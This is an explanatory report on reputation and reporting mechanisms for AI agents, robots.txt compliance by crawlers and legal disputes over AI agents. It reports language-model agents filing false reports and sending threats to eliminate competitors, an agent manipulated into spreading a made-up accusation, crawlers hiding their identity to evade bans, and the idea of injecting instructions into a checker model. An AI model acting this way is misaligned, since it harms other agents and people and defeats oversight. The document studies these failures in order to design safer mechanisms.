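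The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But the network has to start from a set of trusted agents, and a new seller must pay a fee for its first link to one of them. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, honest newcomers are worse off because others can easily change names.

### Separate records for different kinds of work

A single score can mislead even if every rating is honest, because an agent may do one job well and another badly. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. After a task, a verifier records the result and how rigorous the check was. A card gives more weight to recent results and to stronger checks, such as an expert's review instead of an automated scan. A "policy engine" uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, what data it may access, how closely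 to check its work and how large a deposit it must post.

In their example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million, and two agents are candidates. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only 10 security tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. The second has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. The first agent would probably have the higher overall score. The policy engine ignores both debugging records and ranks the second agent higher, and it either rejects the first or requires a larger deposit from it.

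Nobody has yet tested this design, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no established way to measure how strong a check is. Agents and verifiers could also collude to approve bad work. Separate cards each hold less evidence, so an agent with a long record becomes a newcomer again whenever it tries a new type of task. Starting over is reasonable when judging skill but less so when judging honesty. An agent that fabricated its debugging results would be a risky choice for a security audit too, so violations of general norms should probably count on every card.

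Agents that rely too strictly on reputations can also lose the chance to correct them. Chard and colleagues simulated a system in which agents rate one another after each interaction. When agents chose partners at random, the ratings identified liars perfectly (an F1 score of 1.00). When agents dealt only with those that had a good, well-supported score, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody collected new evidence about the rest. Under such a rule, a compliant agent that is new or has an undeserved bad score would have no way to earn a good one. Choosing partners with a probability proportional to their scores kept F1 at 0.94 and still sent some work to low-rated agents.

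### Without fixed identities or honest gossip

The 1998 result depends on two conditions that an open registry does not meet. The first is that agents keep their identities. If violators in the simulation could take a new name whenever another agent marked them, the marks would be useless and the outcome would move back towards 5,897 against 2,634, as if compliant agents remembered nothing. In a Sybil attack, a violator can prepare many names in advance.

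Keeping the same name is not enough if owners can sell it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets the owner of an agent's identity transfer it along with its ratings, so a violator could buy a good record that a compliant agent had earned. *Tempting the Agent* showed that an excellent reputation can be worth abandoning after one large fraud, and selling it is another way to profit from it.

The second condition is that agents tell the truth. In the simulation, violators never spread information, and compliant agents believe any neighbour they have not marked. If violators could lie, a violator that had not been caught yet could falsely accuse compliant agents, and the resulting marks would spread and never expire. The accused agents would lose the protection of the norm, and others would ignore their reports about the real violator.

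Chard and colleagues' simulations suggest that shared ratings can remain reliable when some raters lie. Almost no honest agents got bad reputations while malicious raters were in the minority, but the ratings abruptly became unreliable as the number of malicious raters approached the number of honest ones. Sharing reputations is therefore most likely to protect compliant agents on networks that limit how many identities each owner can have, because a few violators cannot easily create enough identities to outnumber the honest raters.

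## False reports against well-behaved agents

Violators can lie in formal reports as well as in ratings, for instance to get a compliant competitor removed. Ye and Steinhardt tested how readily language models file such false reports and which ways of handling reports best protect compliant agents.

They built three simulations in which agents compete:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent earns a point per vote. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
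- In the chatbot competition, agents meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns a point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 per round, and the remaining fish reproduce. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms call for sustainable catches and honesty about them.

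Runs lasted up to 15 rounds, with half the agents good and half bad. An agent could report others in any round by naming them and giving a reason.

Ye and Steinhardt made four kinds of bad agent. They made one by fine-tuning, or further training, on 20,000 examples of the bad advice and insecure code described earlier. They made the other three with prompts, telling one to win at all costs, hinting to another that it could use the reporting system to eliminate competitors, and telling the third outright to do so. They used each kind in three simulations, for a total of 12 settings.

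### When bad agents lie

At first, any agent that was reported was removed. In marketing and the chatbot competition, fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few bad agents sent messages that threatened competitors or asked other agents to report them.

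In the fishery, the same kind of fine-tuned agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. In marketing, removing any competitor frees up votes, whether or not that competitor follows the norms. In the fishery, agents that overfish reduce everyone's later catches, so even a selfish agent has a particular reason to report them. Fishery agents may also have reported more accurately because they saw what the others had caught, while marketing agents saw only the most popular posts.

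Under either explanation, compliant agents are still vulnerable to an agent determined to win. When Ye and Steinhardt merely prompted bad agents to be aggressive, the fishery runs collapsed within three rounds because false reports had removed most of the agents.

The chatbot results may partly reflect the instructions. Agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt told them to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Combining the two may have given agents the idea of filing false reports. But good agents read the same instruction, and false reports were also common in the marketing setting, where agents did not receive it. The main findings held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

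### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms, starting with the one above, which they call Naive. It removes every reported agent, so it does not protect compliant agents from lies.

Under Checked, a small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. However, a false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If the model wrongly confirms 5% of reports against compliant agents, and its errors are independent, a competitor that reports the same compliant agent 15 times has a 54% chance of getting it removed.

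Backfire adds a penalty by having the platform remove any reporter whose report the model rejects. This stops repeated lies but punishes one honest mistake as harshly as systematic abuse. The platform can also remove a well-behaved agent because the model wrongly rejected its accurate report.

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score, which rises when the model confirms its reports and falls when the model rejects them. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the target. The model checks the target only when this total reaches 2/3, which is also a new agent's score. One report from a new agent therefore triggers a check, but an unreliable agent has to report several times or get other agents to report the same target. An agent can exploit this system by filing accurate reports to offset its false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering.

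EscRepVote makes laundering harder by counting a false report more heavily than an accurate one, and each additional false report more heavily than the last. Neither EscRepVote nor RepVote removes an agent for lying. A false reporter loses influence but stays until someone reports it for a violation and the model confirms the violation.

### How the reliability score works

Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the model has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. Every agent starts as if it had filed *a* = 2 valid reports and *b* = 1 false one, and the penalty factor *k* is 3. The table applies the formulas to an agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports. The middle row shows a simpler rule that Ye and Steinhardt analyse, in which each false report counts three times as much as a valid one but the penalty does not grow.

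| Rule | Reliability | With 10 valid and 10 false | Further reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | (*a* + *v*) / (*a* + *b* + *v* + *f*) | 12/23 = 0.52 | 2 |
| Asymmetric penalties | (*a* + *v*) / (*a* + *b* + *v* + *kf*) | 12/43 = 0.28 | 3 |
| EscRepVote | (*a* + *v*) / (*a* + *b* + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)) | 12/178 = 0.07 | 10 |

The rules also differ in how many false reports they allow. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under asymmetric penalties and only 9 under EscRepVote. The competitor that reports the same compliant agent 15 times would trigger only three checks under EscRepVote, which lowers the chance of a wrongful removal from 54% to 14%.

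But with escalating penalties, honest reporters eventually lose their influence too. If the model rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's score is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show this problem. A permanent forum would have to let penalties for old mistakes expire, or its most active honest monitors would lose their influence.

### Which mechanism worked best

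Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by normalised AUC. As a run goes on, a mechanism removes more violators and more compliant agents, which traces a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Normalised AUC is the area under this curve divided by the area under the curve for random removal, over the same range of false positive rates, so random removal scores 1. For example, if both rates rise steadily until the mechanism has removed 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, the areas are 0.06 and 0.02, and the score is 3.

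A mechanism with a high score may still provide little protection. One that removed 6% of violators and 2% of compliant agents would also score 3, but its *t* − *q*, the earlier measure of protection for a sanction of a given size, would be 0.04 instead of 0.4.

The table shows the results for fine-tuned bad agents and for those told outright to abuse reports.

| | Fine-tuned: marketing | Fine-tuned: chatbots | Fine-tuned: fishery | Told to abuse: marketing | Told to abuse: chatbots | Told to abuse: fishery |
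|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts hinted at or demanded abuse. Such agents file so many false reports that Backfire removes them quickly. But Backfire did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbots, scoring 0.72. A platform that doesn't know what kind of violator it will face is better off with EscRepVote, which also used less computation than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

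Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other penalty factors, they used half as many random starting points to rerun EscRepVote against fine-tuned marketing agents, and it scored 3.40 instead of 2.76.

The gains probably came from filtering out false reports rather than discouraging them. The published instructions included a warning that a report could get its target banned, but no mention of a penalty for false reports. Agents also never learned whether the model had confirmed their reports. Announcing the rule might deter some lies, but it would also show violators how to gain reputations they don't deserve.

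### Doubts about the measured error rates

The measured error rates depend on the language model used to judge which agents had really violated a norm. A more expensive model agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents. When the cheaper model found a violation, the more expensive one agreed 88% to 97% of the time, but the cheaper model missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the more expensive one found.

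These misses affect the false positive rate, because removing a violator that the cheaper model missed counts as removing a compliant agent. Of the 218 agents that the cheaper model cleared in the fishery sample, the more expensive model classified 81 (37%) as violators. The scores may therefore understate how well the mechanisms protected compliant agents, at least in the fishery.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their simulations are simplified and divide agents into good and bad, whereas many real agents would break norms only occasionally. They also point out that a sophisticated violator could attack the model that checks reports. An obvious way is through the reporter's explanation, which the model reads before giving a verdict. A false reporter could fill the explanation with invented evidence or instructions to confirm the violation.

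A violator that can register new names can also avoid the effects of a bad score, because a single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. Chan and colleagues raise floods of spurious reports as an open question, and ask whether reporting systems could require a credential proving that a person is involved. Such a credential would not stop someone from using an honest agent to spread a lie. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a researcher who posed as an agent's owner and gave it a made-up accusation against a person. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook. EscRepVote would lower the deceived agent's reliability, not the impostor's.

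### Rewarding honest reports without a checker

Peer prediction works without a checker by scoring each report against another agent's report on the same thing. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for reviews of products and other matters where no objective answer is available.

Simply paying reviewers to agree with each other does not ensure honest reports. In an example adapted from Miller and colleagues, half of the posts in a forum's review queue are acceptable and half are forbidden. Reviewers see nothing wrong with 85% of the acceptable posts and 45% of the forbidden ones. A reviewer that sees a problem should still expect another reviewer to say "fine" 54% of the time, so if the forum paid for agreement, this reviewer would also say "fine".

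Under peer prediction, the forum turns each report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. The forecast gives a 71% chance that the other reviewer will say "fine" if the report was "fine", and a 54% chance if it was "problem". The reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other reviewer's actual answer. These scores are negative, but the forum can add a constant to make them positive. If the other reviewer is honest, the average scores are as follows.

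| What the reviewer saw | Score for reporting "fine" | Score for reporting "problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| A problem | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty scores higher in both rows, but a false accusation lowers the reviewer's score by only 0.06 points on average, and removing a competitor may be worth much more. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the scores until a lie loses the reviewer more than it could gain. If removing a competitor is worth 1 point, the forum has to multiply the scores by about 16. Luck then matters far more, because an honest reviewer that reports "fine" scores about 14 points less if the other reviewer happens to report a problem.

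The method also depends on most reviewers being honest. With these numbers, if more than about 12% of reviewers always report a problem, a reviewer that sees nothing wrong scores better by reporting a problem too. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half of the agents were bad. The forum could adjust its forecasts for false reports only if it knew roughly how common they were.

Reviewers can also score well without reading anything. If they all say "fine" every time, each scores −0.34, better than any average in the table. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes such uninformative arrangements as a known weakness of peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a designer can adjust the scoring so that honesty scores higher than any other stable arrangement. Reviewers then gain nothing by being lazy, but a competitor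 still has a reason to lie that comes from outside the scoring.

Peer prediction works only if one reviewer's observation helps predict what another will observe. Only the recipient may have seen an abusive private message, in which case the forum has no second report to compare with the first. The method suits public posts better. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring every agent to review another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds. Peer prediction could reward these reviews, and random assignment would make it harder for an agent to single out a competitor.

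### Appeal and reinstatement

Any of these mechanisms will sometimes remove a compliant agent. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, removal is permanent and the accused agent cannot reply. An appeal would let the agent provide evidence that the checker did not have, such as the source for a claim in an advertisement. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, and all of them appeal. If the appeal reinstates 80% of the removed compliant agents and 10% of the removed violators, 54% of violators and 4% of compliant agents stay removed. The difference between the two rates, *t* − *q*, rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

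Few systems seem to offer a way to contest a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed work on AI agents and found only one clear example, which came from general design research rather than a running agent system. Under the procedures proposed in *Delegation Rights* (2026), a platform could suspend a certified agent for a documented violation, such as unauthorised access to data. If the risk is disputed or fixable, the agent should receive notice, a chance to correct the problem, an appeal and a route to recertification. These safeguards matter most when the platform competes with the agent's owner, because the platform may use safety as a pretext to exclude the agent.

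*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations name arbitrators and agree on standards of evidence in advance, but notes that this process works only at human speed. An agent that trades every minute could lose most of its customers before anyone rules on its case. While an appeal is pending, the platform could use one of the milder sanctions Ye and Steinhardt suggest and limit how often the agent acts instead of removing it. This would reduce the harm from a mistake but let a real violator keep acting, though less often.

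The accused agent may also defend itself badly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about language-model agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. In its test scenarios, the agent cannot access the evidence that would refute the accusation, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. A platform should therefore not treat an agent's apology as proof of a violation, and should tell the agent's owner about the accusation as well.

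Some systems reinstate agents without a hearing. In the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed, warnings and suspensions expire after a set time, and a fined firm can regain good standing through clean conduct or credits. In the rating system that Chard and colleagues built, the weight of each rating halves every three days. By their formula, ten false ratings of zero would lower a new agent's score from 0.50 to 0.18, but after nine days without further ratings it would recover to 0.44.

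Automatic recovery helps falsely accused agents that cannot prove their innocence, but it helps violators just as much. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers. After the system identified them, their bad ratings faded, other agents started using them again, and the system had to catch them a second time.

An appeal can separate the two groups, and the platform should also use the result to correct the reporters' records. Under EscRepVote, a false report that the checker wrongly confirms raises the liar's reliability score. If the platform reinstates the victim but doesn't reverse that increase, the liar's next false report will carry more weight.

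## Web crawlers and the robots.txt rule

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations or from networks less than a year old. Web crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, have had a shared norm since 1994. A site's owner uses a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, and each crawler's operator decides whether to obey.

Martijn Koster proposed the robots.txt rule after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, described it as a way to guide robots away from areas such as large archives and temporary pages, and reported that most robots in operation already used it or would soon. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes it as a consensus among most robot authors that nobody enforced.

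For 25 years the robots.txt rule had no official status, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways. In 2022, Koster, Illyes and colleagues made it a proposed IETF standard in *RFC 9309*. They specified how a crawler should read the file, but added no penalties and stressed that the rules are "not a form of access authorization".

### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose a site publishes these four lines at the address /robots.txt:

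```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

A compliant crawler does the following:

1. It downloads the file. It can keep a copy, but should normally fetch a new one after 24 hours.
2. It looks for a group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which here is the only one.
3. It compares the address of each page it wants with the paths in that group. The longest matching path decides, and if no path matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

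The page /about.html matches neither path, so the crawler may fetch it. The page /archive/2019/may.html matches only the "Disallow" line, so the crawler should not fetch it. The page /archive/2026/may.html matches both lines, but the "Allow" path is longer (14 characters versus 9), so the crawler may fetch it.

The last line means that crawlers should wait 30 seconds between requests. Many sites use such a line, but it is not part of the standard, so a crawler can ignore it and still comply.

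A crawler that finds a group of rules under its own name ignores the general group. If the site added a group for "ExampleBot" that banned only /drafts/, ExampleBot would be allowed to fetch the whole archive. An owner who did not know this might accuse a compliant crawler of breaking the rules.

The protocol does not force a crawler to do any of this. Robots.txt is not regimentation, because the crawler checks its own actions and the site's server sends the page to anyone who requests it, unless the owner has set up a separate block. The file also specifies no sanction, so it cannot meet the deterrence condition on its own.

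Violators can use parts of the protocol to harm others. Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path in robots.txt reveals it to everyone. They also require crawlers to treat the whole site as forbidden if a server error prevents them from reading the file. A violator that overloads a server can therefore shut out compliant crawlers while it keeps sending requests.

### How many crawlers comply

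Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured compliance using 40 days of server logs from 36 websites at their university, which recorded 130 crawlers that gave a known name. On one busy site, they also replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter one. The first file allowed almost everything, the second specified a 30-second delay, the third allowed only one section of the site, and the fourth banned crawlers completely. At the university's request, eight crawlers, including those of Google and Bing, were exempt from the last two files.

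The table shows average compliance, weighted by each crawler's number of visits. The figures for each type are based on between 975 and 6,409 visits. The last row also includes types not listed here.

| Type of crawler | 30-second delay | One section only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search optimisation firms | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
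| AI data collection | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engines | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers run by programs | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. The average compliance rates support this, but many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between requests before the robots.txt file included a rule requiring this delay. Compared with the original file, the delay rule significantly raised compliance for 6 of the 27 crawlers tested, and the complete ban did so for 12. Strict rules may therefore change crawlers' behaviour more than the averages suggest.

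The averages for each type of crawler can also be misleading. The figures for AI assistants are the same as those for a single crawler, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. The search engine average of 19% under the complete ban is probably too low, because it seems to include exempt crawlers. All five search engines for which Kim and colleagues give separate results complied on at least 36% of visits. Weighting by visits also gives violators more influence on the averages, since a crawler that obeys a complete ban has little reason to keep returning.

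An operator's public promise to respect robots.txt predicted compliance better than the type of crawler did. The detailed results cover 18 crawlers whose operators had made this promise. Eleven of them, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, obeyed the complete ban on at least 92% of visits. Six, including Apple's Applebot, obeyed on fewer than 5%, and the remaining one seems to have been exempt. None of the 10 crawlers without a known promise obeyed on more than 38% of visits. Kim and colleagues also cite a smaller study of seven AI crawlers, in which the six whose operators had promised to comply did so. ByteDance had made no promise for the seventh, Bytespider, and it did not comply.

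In the tests of the two strictest files, 15 of 47 crawlers did not fetch robots.txt. On other sites, whose files did not change, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. When a site tightens its rules, even a well-meaning operator may therefore not notice right away.

These results come mainly from one university site in early 2025 and cover only crawlers that gave a known name. They mostly exclude violators that looked like ordinary browsers, so compliance among all automated visitors is probably lower.

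### Detecting violations and responding to them

A site can easily detect many violations of robots.txt, because its log records which page each visitor requested and when. Working out who sent a request is harder. Anyone can use the name of a well-known crawler, and a site that gives Google's crawler special access gives others a reason to impersonate it.

Kim and colleagues looked for impersonation by checking which network each request came from. If more than 90% of a crawler's visits came from one network, they treated visits from other networks as suspicious. They found suspicious visits under the names of 18 crawlers, usually only a few for each. Of Googlebot's 9,103 visits, 33 looked suspicious. The university already filtered out some likely impostors, so other sites may see more impostors.

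This method can also lead to false accusations. Most visits from AhrefsBot, the crawler of the search optimisation firm Ahrefs, came from a commercial hosting company, so the method flagged visits from Ahrefs's own network. Signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, would let a site check the sender without this sort of guess.

Some responses to unwanted crawlers are much safer for compliant crawlers than others. A rate limit can enforce the 30-second delay by refusing any request that arrives sooner, which doesn't affect crawlers that already wait. Some site owners use "tarpits", which feed crawlers an endless supply of fake pages. If the owner disallows the tarpit in robots.txt, a crawler that obeys the file will never enter it.

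CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs, are a poor way to enforce the norm. They slow down human visitors and stop compliant crawlers, and Kim and colleagues report that recent AI can solve them easily. Blocking a network address is more direct, but it can also stop innocent users who share the address.

Blocking every crawler that gives its name is even worse for compliant crawlers, because it penalizes crawlers for identifying themselves honestly. If every compliant crawler identifies itself but only half of the violators do, the block stops half of the violators (*t* = 0.5) and all of the compliant crawlers (*q* = 1), so *t* − *q* is −0.5.

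Robots.txt bans may already be keeping out the AI crawlers that obey them while leaving the content to those that don't. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter on the most actively maintained sites in the collections studied. It also cites figures from Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted crawlers, showing that site owners ban GPTBot by name more often than any other AI crawler. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPTBot obeyed the complete ban on every visit.

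Owners have an understandable reason for these bans. A search engine that copies a page can send readers to it, but an AI system may answer their question itself. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches, in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

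Site owners could charge crawlers for access instead of banning them, and *terms.txt* proposes a protocol for consent and payment. Compliant crawlers could then keep their access, and owners would earn some revenue. But owners can collect fees only from operators that identify themselves, and small operators may not be able to afford the fees. Owners would still have to detect and block crawlers that took pages without paying.

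### Cloudflare's accusation and the one-page visitor

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading these rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, reported that Perplexity first used its declared crawler but appeared to hide its identity when blocked. They also accused it of ignoring or failing to fetch robots.txt. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Neowin, in *Perplexity's stealth crawlers exposed in new Cloudflare report*, expected this to affect Perplexity's access to sites protected by Cloudflare.

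Perplexity rejected the accusation, arguing that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler. Both companies had money at stake, since Cloudflare sells blocking services and Perplexity's answers depend on access to other people's pages.

Kim and colleagues' earlier measurements are independent of both Cloudflare and Perplexity, but they don't settle the dispute, because their figures for Perplexity cover only its declared crawler and Cloudflare's accusation concerned undeclared ones. Perplexity had not promised that its declared crawler would follow robots.txt. The crawler complied on 90% of visits when the file allowed one section of the site and on 20% when it banned all crawling.

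The standard is unclear on whether an assistant that fetches one page for one user is a crawler. Koster and colleagues define crawlers broadly as "automated clients", which would include such an assistant. But their example is a search engine that follows links from page to page to build an index, which is a very different activity.

One reason to treat the assistant like a browser is that the user could have opened the same page by hand. Another is that applying a ban on crawlers to the assistant could block people who rely on software to read the web from pages open to everyone else. However, the owner still pays to serve the page and may lose the reader, who sees only the assistant's answer.

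Many single visits can also add up to a heavy load. Across the 36 university sites, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request, made 3,029 visits and downloaded 0.98 gigabytes. GPTBot, which collects data for OpenAI's models, made 1,225 visits and downloaded 0.25 gigabytes. A rate limit would address this load regardless of the program's name. For other concerns, it seems best for operators to use separate names for fetching pages at users' request and collecting training data, as OpenAI does, so that site owners can set a different rule for each.

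### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A lawsuit over a shopping agent raised the same question. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against hacking.

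The dispute was mainly about the assistant not identifying itself as an AI agent. In a letter before the suit, Amazon (2025) argued that this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of using legal threats to block innovation. Amazon also had a competing interest, as it had launched its own AI agents that year.

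On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then cancelled it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws.

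Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity's side of this argument. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned with Mozilla and others that letting website owners police the tools people use to access their sites would harm competition. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a separate brief arguing that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research.

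Smith wrote that the ruling creates no general law for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds or on different facts. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but those terms bind its customers, so enforcing them may mean penalizing the shopper rather than the company that built the agent.

The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

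The evening before it filed the complaint, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. It objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

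An agent loses by identifying itself if the shop uses that information only to block it. Smith noted that the identification Amazon wanted would have let the company block Comet's assistant. Suppose access to a shop is worth 1 to an agent, and the shop blocks every agent that identifies itself but detects only 40% of those that don't. An agent that identifies itself gets 0, while one that hides gets 0.6 on average. If the shop instead admitted identified agents for a fee of 0.2, each would get 0.8.

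## Norms in large groups of AI agents

The disputes over crawlers and shopping agents concern one agent's conduct towards one site. When many agents deal with one another, a monitor also has to consider what they do together. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and two thousand form about four times as many. If it takes three agents to do something harmful, a monitor of a thousand agents has about 166 million possible groups to consider.

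Many of these pairs will never interact, and a monitor needs to read a public post only once, however many agents see it. But false alarms add up over pairs just as they do over an agent's actions. Suppose 1,000 compliant agents all deal with one another, and a collusion monitor flags one innocent pair in a thousand. It will flag about 500 pairs, which will include about 63% of the agents if the errors are independent.

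### Harm without a violation

A monitor that compares each action with the norms will miss harm that many permitted actions cause together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups of agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the road with less traffic. Of the 240 people in the study, 129 had an average journey of less than an hour, but no agent did. According to the study, this happened because the agents applied similar decision rules to the same information. None of them broke a rule, so there would be no agent to sanction.

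Giving agents different information can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Gemini completed 5.04 jobs on average. They completed 5.50 when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Different numbers didn't help agents running on Haiku, which made the same choice whatever number they received.

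Sometimes the rules themselves cause the harm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* gives the example of trading firms that compete to react first to price changes. A new cable cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Every firm has to keep paying for faster equipment, because a firm that stops will lose to faster rivals. An exchange could end the race by processing orders in frequent batches, so that a few milliseconds no longer matter.

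### When two owners' norms conflict

Agents with different owners may also be subject to incompatible norms. In the experiment by Abdullah X described earlier, an organisation called Alpha forbids its agents to pass a confidential file to another organisation without approval. Suppose Alpha's agent has submitted a report to a marketplace run by a second organisation, Beta. Beta requires agents to attach the source of every figure by the end of the day, and the report's only source is the confidential file.

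| What the agent does | Alpha's norm | Beta's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches the file | violated | kept |
| Leaves the file out | kept | violated |
| Gets Alpha's approval, then attaches the file | kept | kept |

If Alpha doesn't answer in time, the agent will break one norm or the other. It will then face a sanction it could not avoid, even if both monitors judge the facts correctly. Beta could let an owner's confidentiality rule override its own rule about sources, but violators could then claim confidentiality to hide invented figures. A better solution would be for Beta to suspend its deadline while a request for approval is pending.

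Agents may not ask for approval even when they can. In Abdullah X's experiment, agents earned a reward of 10 for taking the forbidden route and 9 for taking the approved one. When the system neither explained nor enforced the rule, the share of runs with violations rose from 0% to 20.8% as the reward for handling the file inside Alpha fell from 10 to 2.

Designers can look for conflicts in advance by comparing norms in pairs, but if a thousand owners each add one norm, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. Comparing pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more norms. Suppose an agent must submit a report by noon and must get a reviewer's approval first, but the reviewer may not approve anything before 1 p.m. Any two of these norms are compatible, but the agents can't follow all three.

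### Why teams overlook safety problems

Groups can neglect a norm even when all the agents have the same owner and goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to sacrifice one goal for the other.

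Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

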